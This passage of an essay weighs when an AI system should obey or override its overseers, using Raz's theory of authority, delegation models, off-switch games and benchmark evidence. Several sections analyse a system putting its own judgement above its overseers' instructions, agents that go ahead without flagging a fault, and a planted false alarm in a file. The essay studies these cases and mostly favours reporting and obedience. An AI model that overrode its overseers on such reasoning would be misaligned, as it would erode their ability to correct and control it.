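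Quigley accepts both ends of this range but objects that Raz ignored the middle. Many directives are suspicious, meaning that something about them would make a sensible person stop and think, but they are neither obviously wrong nor beyond the subject's power to assess. If the sick relative lives several hours away, and the trip involves petrol stations and a night in a hotel, it is no longer obvious whether the man should go or stay at home. Quigley says that neither obeying without thought nor defying on instinct is attractive in such cases.

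Whether an exception for emergencies could deal with these cases depends on what counts as an emergency. When stakes are high and time is short, people often have more reason to defer, as in David Estlund's example of a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash. Raz also mentioned directives that violate fundamental human rights. Some violations are plain to everyone, but others depend on whether a use of force was proportionate, and Quigley points out that an ordinary soldier would normally defer on that sort of question. A bomber pilot ordered to destroy a city late in a war that is largely won has reason to stop and think, even though his superiors can offer a coherent argument that the raid will save lives overall.

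Neither the 90-day rule nor its application on the day is a clear mistake, so under Raz's distinction the system should delete the records. The distinction is also difficult to apply because the system has to judge which mistakes are clear. In the 80 private-data decisions where it has no special information, it is wrong more than a third of the time. If it is as confident in those cases as in the others, it will see many of the overseers' correct answers as clear mistakes.

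### Looking for the parts where authority fails

In the 2006 article, Raz added that someone has authority over a domain only if there is no part of it where that person "can be known to fail" the conditions of authority. So even if the AI system's overseers are generally better than it at handling private data, they have no authority over the kinds they are known to handle worse.

The rule works well when people can recognise the weak part before they decide anything about it. Suppose all 20 special cases concerned files that the system had itself converted from an older format, and anyone could identify those files. The team could then treat converted files as a separate domain, and the system could follow instructions about the rest without reconsidering them. If the overseers are less competent than the system at coding as a whole, it is still worth checking for a part where they are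 more competent, which in this case is private data.

Accidental expertise usually has no such mark, so the meaning of "can be known" matters here. Quigley distinguishes two readings. If the words cover only failures that people can see at once, the rule adds little to the exception for clear mistakes. They may also cover failures that people could discover by investigating. Raz did write that people extend their inquiries when an issue is important, and that this applies to establishing whether an authority exists. But checking the government's general record won't help the man in the travel case, because he would learn only that it is usually right about pandemics. He has to weigh all the reasons for and against his own trip. If everyone does that whenever something important looks suspicious, directives exclude people's own reasoning only in unimportant cases and in cases that raise no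 suspicion.

I think a reading between these is possible. The system can often ask whether it has relevant information that its overseers lacked when they gave the instruction, without asking what the right decision is. The chemist set the 90-day rule in January and the blood result arrived in March, so she cannot have taken the result into account. Deciding what is relevant takes some judgement, but far less than working out a whole policy on health records. The system can recognise a part of a domain defined this way in advance, even though nobody can list the cases in it in advance.

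### Weighing instead of replacing

Perhaps the system doesn't need boundaries between domains. It could give each directive great weight but still make the decision itself, as Himma recommends. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz considered a version of this in which people correct for their own bias by treating the authority's reasons as, say, 20 per cent stronger than they seem. He thought it would fail because whenever such people still disagreed with the authority, they would make mistakes at their own higher rate. The supplier gains nothing by obeying only the awards it agrees with for the same reason. In a later passage, quoted in McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), Raz applied the same idea to expert advice, and claimed that people don't benefit from it unless they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

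Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief, and Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* recounts her numerical version. Suppose an authority gives a claim a probability of 0.78 and your own reasons point the other way. If you mix the two, you end up below 0.78, though by assumption the authority's figure was more likely to be right.

Quigley replies that this track-record argument assumes there is no other relevant information, and that people who still disagree with an authority after allowing for their own bias often do so because they have such information. Popowicz points out that a patient can tell a doctor about symptoms the doctor has no other way of knowing about, whereas a layman asking Peter Higgs about quarks has nothing to add.

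In the coding example, the disagreement depends on whether the system can tell when it is more likely than its overseers to be right. Suppose its errors are independent of theirs within each group of private-data decisions. The system and its overseers will disagree in about 39 of the 100 decisions, and the overseers will be right in about 27 of those. If the system can't tell which disagreements it is right about, Raz is correct and it should follow its overseers every time. But in the 20 cases with special information, the system is right in about 93 per cent of the disagreements, while in the other 80 the overseers are right in about 86 per cent. A system that can tell the two groups apart can follow its overseers only in the 80 cases without special information, and so get 92 of the 100 decisions right instead of 85.

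The system gains 35 percentage points of accuracy each time it correctly identifies a special case and follows its own judgement, and loses 27.5 each time it wrongly thinks it has special information. So the policy improves accuracy overall if more than 44 per cent of the cases it picks out are genuine. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because the system is likely to be badly confused when it wrongly thinks it has special information.

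Quigley suggests that people might disobey an authority only when their confidence that it is wrong passes a threshold, such as 75 per cent, which would depend on the stakes and on how well they know their own limits. Raz's view comes close to requiring certainty, which Quigley thinks suitable for children at most. Perry anticipated the idea of a threshold in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (1989), arguing that people have ways of dealing with uncertainty that still take the underlying reasons into account, whereas Raz's exclusionary reasons shut them out. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, jurors consider all the evidence but need more than a slight balance of it to convict.

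Lange offers the most detailed rule of this kind, though it is meant for people deciding whether to believe an AI system. Under this rule, users should defer to a system of proven reliability unless the question lies outside the domain in which it has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The rule also fits quite well when an AI system is deciding whether to defer to its overseers. The blood result is evidence that the chemist did not consider. Lange also suggests that users with such evidence can give it to the AI and ask for a new assessment. A system can do the same with its overseers.

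But weighing still requires domains. One of Lange's four conditions explicitly mentions a validated domain, and the others need one too, because a source is comparably reliable only on some range of questions. Thresholds also require domains. Even if the AI system's confidence in its own answers is perfectly accurate, the system has to compare that confidence with how often its overseers are right, which is 85 per cent for private data in general, 60 per cent where the system has special information and 91.25 per cent where it doesn't. A system that is 80 per cent sure should follow its overseers if the relevant figure is 85 or 91.25 per cent, but not if it is 60 per cent.

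Weighing also settles only what to believe. McMyler gives the example of copying a neighbour's gardening because she is better at it. That isn't obeying her, since she has given no instruction. But the chemist has given one, and her colleagues may be relying on it.

### Obedience as a habit

Quigley proposes that people should obey a reasonably just state out of habit. A habit in this sense is automatic, and people can train it, but unusual circumstances interrupt it. Philip Pettit's example is a cowboy who rides beside a herd on a familiar path and steers only when something spooks the cattle. Similarly, commuters don't think about their route each morning unless they hear that a road is closed. They needn't look for every closure in the city, but they shouldn't ignore one they know about.

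Once a habit has been interrupted, no reason is off limits, and this is how it differs from an exclusionary reason. Quigley gives the example of an office worker who may go home when the day's work is done but shouldn't do so often, and has therefore decided not to consider it from day to day. Over lunch she mentions today as an example and realises that it would be a very good day to leave early, since she has nothing to do and hasn't left early in months. If her policy is exclusionary, she has to stay at her desk, even though she has already done the thinking that the policy was meant to save. Quigley finds this bizarre, and it is if the point was to save effort. Staying makes more sense if she made the policy because every day looks to her like a good day to leave early.

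Habits of obedience don't require people to trust themselves on everything. People who stop to think may find that they don't know enough, and then they should defer. Obedience strengthens the habit and exceptions weaken it, so keeping a good habit is itself some reason to obey. But a habit can become so strong that people obey when they should have stopped.

This picture is attractive for AI systems because developers already train dispositions into them. But one of Quigley's reasons for it, that constant deliberation exhausts people, is weaker for AI, since a system may be able to reconsider every instruction with little effort. The risk that deliberation leads to worse decisions remains, and it depends on the group of cases. For the 80 private-data decisions without special information, a system that stops and decides for itself does much worse than one that obeys.

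The proposal also shifts the problem of domains rather than solving it, because habits have no precise boundaries, as Quigley admits. A habit's limits depend on what strikes people as unusual, and most adults have years of experience living under laws. What an AI system treats as unusual depends on its training. It might overlook the blood result, or it might stop at harmless oddities or at a false alarm that somebody planted in a file to make it set aside its instructions.

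### A rule the AI system could follow

The most usable of these ideas is the 2006 rule, applied to parts of a domain that the system can recognise without first working out the right answer, such as code that touches private data or files that arrived after the instruction. The team should keep a part separate only if it has some measured evidence of how well each side performs there. The exception for clear mistakes can stay, as long as the system applies it to things like typing errors and not to everything it is confident about. Weighing is a good way for the system to form its opinion, but using it to decide whether to obey is risky until someone has checked that the system's confidence matches its accuracy on decisions of that kind.

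By default, the AI system would obey out of habit, as Quigley's citizen does. When something interrupts the habit, the citizen deliberates freely and then acts, but the AI system could report what it has noticed and let its overseers decide again. On the ninetieth day, it would hold off on deleting the volunteer's records and message the chemist about the blood result, because a day's delay does little harm and nobody can undo the deletion.

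Accidental expertise has force mainly because citizens cannot get an answer from the government in time. The man in the travel case would have no dilemma if he could ring an official, explain, and get a waiver within the hour. An AI system can usually reach its overseers. If the system is more accurate than its overseers in the 20 special cases only because of what it knows, then telling them should raise their accuracy there to about 95 per cent. That gives 965 right answers in the year, the same as letting the system decide those cases itself. A false alarm does much less harm under this arrangement, because the overseers still make the decision and lose only the few minutes spent reading the message.

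Reporting won't always be enough. The chemist may be asleep when a decision can't wait, or the system may make a thousand such decisions in an hour. Some of its conclusions may also be hard to explain. For example, it may correctly predict from a faint pattern in ten thousand old error logs that a piece of code will leak data, but be unable to give her a reason she could check.

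## When to hand over one kind of decision

An AI system that has no time to report to its overseers, or cannot explain what it has noticed, can only go ahead or hold back, so its overseers must settle beforehand which decisions it may make alone. Economists call this delegation, and the person who hands over the decision the principal. The research team could, for example, delegate the choice of synthesis routes but keep the choice of which compounds to make.

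Delegation is different from a lapse of authority. If the chemist is busy, she can delegate the choice of routes while she is still the better judge of them, and take it back next week. Her authority can also lapse without her delegating anything.

### Two questions about one decision

Whether the system does better by deferring to its overseers is a different question from whether the overseers do better by delegating to the system. The first depends on the reasons that apply to the system, and the second depends on what the overseers want. They are easy to confuse because a yes to one means a no to the other when both sides have the same aims and the same evidence, but this no longer holds when their evidence differs.

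Suppose the overseers are right 85 per cent of the time about each kind of decision below, both sides know this, and only accuracy matters. The figures are invented.

| Kind of decision | System's accuracy, on the system's evidence | System's accuracy, on the overseers' evidence | Does the system expect to do better by deferring? | Do the overseers expect to do better by delegating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
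| Tests for new code | 95% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Waste disposal | 70% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Synthesis routes | 95% | 80% | No | No |
| Solvents | 75% | 92% | Yes | Yes |

The system has compared its synthesis routes with 4,000 published ones, but the overseers have tried only 20 of its plans in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Both sides reason correctly from what they know, and each expects better results if it keeps the decision. Who should prevail when they openly disagree is a separate problem. For solvents, the chemist has just finished a blind trial in which the system did well, but the system still relies on an older test, so each side would rather let the other choose.

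Sharing the results would resolve the solvent case immediately, but it might not resolve the route case, because the overseers would have to rely on the system's report of how well it did on its own tests.

### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study when a principal should delegate. They note that people often delegate to someone whose aims differ from their own. Investors would rather not pay financial advisers' fees, for example, but they use advisers because the advice is worth more than the fee. In their account, delegation should depend on three properties of the agent who decides for the principal: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

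They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same decisions, so that only its beliefs differ from hers. She is uncertain what those beliefs are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that she should be willing to let the agent decide, whatever the decision is, if and only if she totally trusts it. This means that for every quantity X and number t, if she learned that the agent expected X to be at least t, she would expect X to be at least t too. If the chemist learned that the system expected a yield of at least 70 per cent, she would have to expect at least 70 per cent herself, and likewise for costs, fumes and everything else she might have to decide about.

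Total trust does not require the principal to copy the agent's probabilities. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in one of two states, which the principal thinks equally likely. If the first state is the true one, the agent gives it a probability of 80 per cent. If the second is, the agent gives it 90 per cent. The principal can bet on either state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Betting on her own, she expects to gain nothing. The agent always bets on the true state, so she expects to gain 1 by delegating. Yet if she learned the agent's probabilities, she could work out which state was true and be certain of it, while the agent would remain uncertain.

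### Why handing over everything demands so much

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ from the principal's. They prove that she can rationally delegate every decision only if the agent prefers one option to another whenever she would, once she knew what it believed and wanted. It also follows that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must think the first at least as likely as the second once she has that knowledge.

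The requirement is much weaker for one kind of decision, as the paper's example of a bet on rain shows. The bet costs some amount and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, while the agent puts it at either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes the agent is far too timid, and that rain is certain when the agent's estimate is 60 per cent and impossible when it is 40.

If the bet costs 0.50, she expects to break even by deciding for herself. The agent buys the bet only when it puts rain at 60 per cent, and then it always rains, so by delegating she gains 0.50 half the time, or 0.25 on average. The agent always buys the bet if it costs less than 0.40 and never buys it if it costs more than 0.60, and she would do the same. Delegating doesn't leave her worse off at any price.

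Yet she and the agent disagree. Suppose the bet costs 0.90 and she learns that the agent gives rain a 60 per cent probability. She would want to buy the bet, and the agent would refuse. The agent's refusal leaves her no worse off as long as her only alternative is to decide without knowing its probability, because then she would refuse too.

She would lose by delegating if the bet were offered at 0.90 only on days when the agent puts rain at 60 per cent. She would buy it every time and gain 0.10, while the agent would turn it down. The proof for universal delegation works the same way. Wherever the principal would disagree with the agent after learning its beliefs and values, one can construct a choice that matters only in those circumstances, and she would lose by delegating it.

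The proof therefore assumes that such choices are available. For any two options, there must be a third that gives the first's results in some circumstances and the second's in the rest. The agent must also be certain of its beliefs and values, and the proof has technical conditions on ties and on options with a guaranteed result. A team that delegates only the choice between synthesis routes may never face the awkward choices, so it can tolerate disagreements that would rule out handing over the whole laboratory. It must still be able to tell which decisions are of the kind it delegated.

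### When better information is not enough

Delegating one kind of decision can still be a mistake. In another example from the paper, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice can open it and get the amount inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would open the first box unless he had ruled out the 8, and Alice would get 2.33 on average by letting him decide.

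But Bob's interests differ from Alice's. If the box is opened, he gets either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability, and he knows which. When he gets 4 more, he always opens the box, so his extra information doesn't help her and she still averages 2. When he gets 3 less, he opens it only if he has ruled out the −5, and she averages 1.83. Overall, she averages 1.92 by delegating, slightly less than the 2 she averages by deciding alone.

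An AI system rewarded for finishing experiments might run too many of them, and one trained to be very cautious might turn down good ones. Testing the system's yield forecasts would not reveal either problem.

An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, can change whether a principal should delegate, even if the agent knows no more than the principal. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three and two better ones. They share the same values and way of reasoning, but Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her a fee of 1 each time. In the laboratory, an AI system that can run a synthesis robot all night will have opportunities that the chemist lacks, but it will also be able to make mistakes that she couldn't, such as starting forty bad reactions overnight. Herrmann and colleagues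 stress that greater reach can make delegation much worse.

The team can also limit the information the system receives. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider how to delegate when nobody knows whether the AI is aligned. In their model, the best restrictions on its inputs are asymmetric. In a medical case, they might allow information about whether a treatment will succeed but restrict information about whether it will do harm. One plausible reason is that a misaligned system could use accurate predictions of harm to choose the patients the treatment would hurt most.

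### How far to trust the model

All these results concern ideal reasoners, who have exact probabilities for everything and always choose the option with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds, and that neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with context. They defend it as a benchmark, and argue that if universal delegation is hard to justify even for a rational, transparent agent, it will be harder to justify for an opaque one.

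That defence works well for the result about universal delegation. It is weaker for the more encouraging result about single kinds of decision, because a real principal may be badly wrong about how the agent will make those decisions. The part of the model that covers uncertain future decisions also allows only accepting or rejecting a gamble, whereas a chemist often has a dozen routes to choose from.

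A team could instead learn from experience, by delegating some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results. In the extended version of the paper (2025), Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning algorithm, which generally settled on the better policy. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A team can tolerate ten badly sorted tables while it learns what to delegate, but it can't let ten explosions happen to gather the same evidence.

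### The off-switch game

Research on the system's question began with the worry that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can take an action it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

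If the human always judges correctly what is good for her, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, which is also the robot's objective. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The gain from asking first can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If it asks first, there is a 90 per cent chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

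Neth argues that asking may stop being worthwhile if the assistant can misunderstand the answer. With these numbers, if the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, one time in fifty, asking is worth about 39.7, which is less than booking without asking. Neth adds that some otherwise reasonable agents would avoid the information, for instance because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes and so to the risk of misleading evidence.

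Human error has the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let its passenger decide when to switch it off. They prove that a robot certain of what the human wants has reason to wait for her decision only if she never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But making robots as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them.

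### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from the orders it receives, and may disobey them. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order if and only if the human never gives a bad one. As it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best thing to do.

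All human overseers sometimes give bad orders, but the proof counts against obeying them only on the assumption that the robot has a correct picture of the things a person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a picture that left some of these things out. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose picture included irrelevant extras erred towards obedience and still did better than the always-obedient robot.

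An AI system could make the same mistake in the laboratory if it assumed that the team cared only about yield, cost and time. Suppose the building shares its ventilation with a nursery, and the chemist chooses a slow and expensive route because it doesn't smell. The system would treat that choice as a plain error and correct it. Carey and Everitt note that a system of this type can also ignore instructions because it started with inaccurate beliefs about what people want, so the instructions may not correct the errors that matter.

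Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often it can make sense of an order as something a person might want. If it often can't, it is probably missing something and should go on obeying. The system in the laboratory could likewise treat the chemist's expensive route as a sign that it doesn't yet know what she cares about.

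### Acting and deferring, with numbers

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for the value of deferring to someone who makes mistakes. This formula lets us compare two kinds of decision in the research team's laboratory.

Suppose that the system's overseers judge its proposals correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether the proposals are good or bad. A good proposal is worth 10 if it goes ahead, a bad one costs 10, and a rejected one is worth nothing. The system's coding proposals are good 98 per cent of the time. Its value-laden proposals, such as whether to tell volunteers about a worrying but uncertain test result, are good only 60 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented too.)

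If the system acts on its coding proposals without asking, each is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6 on average. If it defers, a good proposal goes ahead only when the overseers correctly approve it, and a bad one only when they wrongly approve it, so the average is 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.8. The same sums for the other cases give these results:

| Proposals | Share that are good | Cost of a bad one | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
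|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98% | 10 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Coding, with costly failures | 98% | 1,000 | −10.2 | 6.82 |
| Value-laden | 60% | 10 | 2 | 5 |

When the harm from a bad proposal equals the benefit from a good one, the familiar rule applies that the more accurate side should decide. The system should defer if its overseers are right more often than its proposals are good, so it should act alone on ordinary coding proposals and defer on value-laden ones.

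The rule fails when mistakes do enough harm. Out of 1,000 coding proposals, 980 are good and 20 are bad. The overseers wrongly reject 98 of the good ones, losing 10 units of value each time, or 980 in total, and correctly stop 18 of the bad ones. If each bad proposal would do more than about 54 units of harm, stopping those 18 saves more than the wrong rejections lose. At 1,000 units of harm each, the system does much better by deferring to its overseers, although it is right 98 per cent of the time and they are right only 90 per cent of the time.

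A system's higher accuracy does not by itself make human review worthless, because the reviewer still catches some of the system's errors. The chemist might lose her authority to choose between two safe routes, where a mistake would only slightly reduce the yield, while the system still has good reason to let her stop a plan before anyone carries it out.

Review also takes people's time. If that time added 1 to the loss per review, review would still be well worth doing for value-laden proposals and for code that could do serious damage, but it would increase the total loss for ordinary code.

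### Errors that both sides share

The overseers can catch the system's mistakes only if they don't make the same ones. The figure of 90 per cent is based on the assumption that they recognise a bad proposal as easily as a good one, but the proposals that fool a very capable system may be the ones that would fool anyone. If the overseers missed all 20 bad proposals and still rejected 98 good ones, review would do only harm.

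How many they need to catch depends on how large the loss from a failure is. If the loss is 100, they need to catch at least 10 of the 20 to make up for the good proposals they reject. If it is 1,000, they need to catch only one.

Overseers can easily lose this independence without noticing. They may check the system's code with tests that the system wrote, read its summary of a file instead of the file, or ask another copy of the system for a second opinion. After approving 49 good proposals in a row, they may also read the fiftieth less carefully.

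Different information is a good source of independence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI system knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

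If the AI system always asks before running code and says nothing about the code, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has the new operating system, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the system runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which could crash her computer. If the system could tell her which code it had and leave the decision to her, the average would be 2.

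Garber and colleagues prove that, when asking has no downside and both sides reason perfectly, either the human or the AI system can safely make every decision if the other has no relevant information to add. When both have relevant information, giving the human more sometimes makes it best for the AI system to ask her less often.

Asking can also fail because the overseer doesn't know what a question means. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a chief executive who oversees a coding agent but can't read code. The agent is about to restructure the company's login software, and only the agent can tell whether the change is sound. There is a 70 per cent chance that the change is sound and worth 430, and a 30 per cent chance that it contains a fault that makes it worth −840.

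On average the change is worth 49, so if the agent simply asks for permission, she will give it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. An agent that has found the fault so gains nothing by asking, and in Tong's model, where it can only ask or go ahead, it goes ahead. If she understood that the agent asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop the change. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth 96 more on average than always going ahead.

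A real agent could usually describe the fault, but this is little help to the chemist if she can't check the description. The research team could agree with its AI system that it will request a code review only when it has found something wrong, and will send routine questions separately. If it requested a review of every change, the chemist would learn nothing from the request, and at odds like these she would be right to approve the change.

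## Where AI systems exceed their overseers

Raz's test is whether a particular AI system would act better by following its own overseers on the decisions they actually face. Few published studies measure this. Most compare a system with a hired expert who works alone, on questions chosen because the answers are easy to mark. The chemist in the example has colleagues, old notebooks, software and quite possibly a second AI system that checks the first. The studies are still useful evidence of where a system is likely to be ahead, as long as readers consider how her situation differs from the hired expert's.

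### Software and AI research

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The agent's *time horizon* is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

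The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

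The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for the rest.

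Multiplying task length by the same factor does not raise difficulty by the same amount each time, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

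The bigger problem in applying Raz's test is that METR's human professionals differ from many overseers. They have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An overseer often knows the code because she or a colleague wrote it. METR adds that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

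Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is closer to the right comparison because a real overseer would apply this sort of standard, though one employer is a narrow basis for a general claim.

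Commentators disagree about how much worse AI systems do on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, puts the gap at a factor of two or three in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Some of this disagreement probably comes from Naam's starting point, which is an extrapolation from a general capability index rather than a measured horizon. But even a factor of two matters to a team deciding whether to hand over a day's work or half a day's.

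AI competence also varies widely within software work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). "AI research" is therefore too broad a unit for judging whether OpenAI's staff have lost their authority, just as "coding" was in the example of the health records.

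METR found similar unevenness among tasks of about the same length. GPT-5, an older model, had a 50 per cent time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its 50 per cent success rate therefore didn't mean it had an even chance on each task. An overseer who could recognise in advance the tasks it always completes could safely leave those to the system.

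Much of the difference seems to depend on whether success is easy to check. Redwood explains that an agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its code until it passes them. That doesn't work when nobody can say exactly what a good result is. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

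### Mathematics

AI systems have their clearest lead in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. It also mentions formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

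These successes show how well the systems perform at their best, not how reliably they perform. Suppose a system attempts a theorem ten times and nine of the attempts are nonsense. If a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step, accepts the tenth, the theorem is true and the other nine have wasted only computing time. A system's best attempt is a fair measure of its competence when an easy, dependable check can identify it. The chemist has no such check for synthesis routes. If nine of ten planned routes fail, somebody has to buy reagents and run reactions to find the good one.

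Human authority also has little role where a proof checker can verify the result. An overseer can't make a false lemma true by instruction, and she has no reason to try. She might well instruct the system on which theorem is worth the effort. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This division of work doesn't prove that people are better than the AI at the tasks they have kept.

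### Chemistry and laboratory biology

There is less evidence about the system's other job. Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested models and chemists on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study, although they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked practical questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22 per cent right in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent. Both studies tested models now well out of date, so the gap has probably widened.

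But choosing a synthesis route in a particular lab takes more than answering questions about chemistry. The chemist may know that the bottle on the shelf is three years old, or that another group has booked the cold room for the week of the second step. A written test gives everyone the same information, so it leaves out much of what she knows.

Studies of whether AI helps novices don't directly compare the system's judgement with an expert's. Novices may do badly even when the system's judgement is excellent, because they may contaminate a culture while following perfect instructions or get useless advice by asking the wrong question. If they do well, the system evidently knows things that novices don't, but the experienced chemist in Raz's comparison may already know them.

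The team could run its own trial. For each of the next 50 compounds, the chemist and the system would each pick one of two routes before anyone started, and the team would try both. Even so, 50 compounds might be too few to show who chooses better. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the chemist 80 per cent, as in the earlier figures, exactly one of them would be right for about 13 compounds, and on average the system would be right for 9 of those. If the two were equally good, the system would still be right for at least 9 of the 13 about 13 per cent of the time. A real lead of ten points could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and a team that stops after 50 compounds may either miss a real difference or infer one that doesn't exist.

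### Forecasting

Forecasting contests are fairer in one way, because people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In the summer of 2026, the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two groups were probably about equally good.

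Until recently, whether AI systems outperformed people on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, depended on which people one counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI system ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3 per cent. But it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

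AI systems then took the top two places in the Cup in September 2026, the news agency AFP reported. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats this as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

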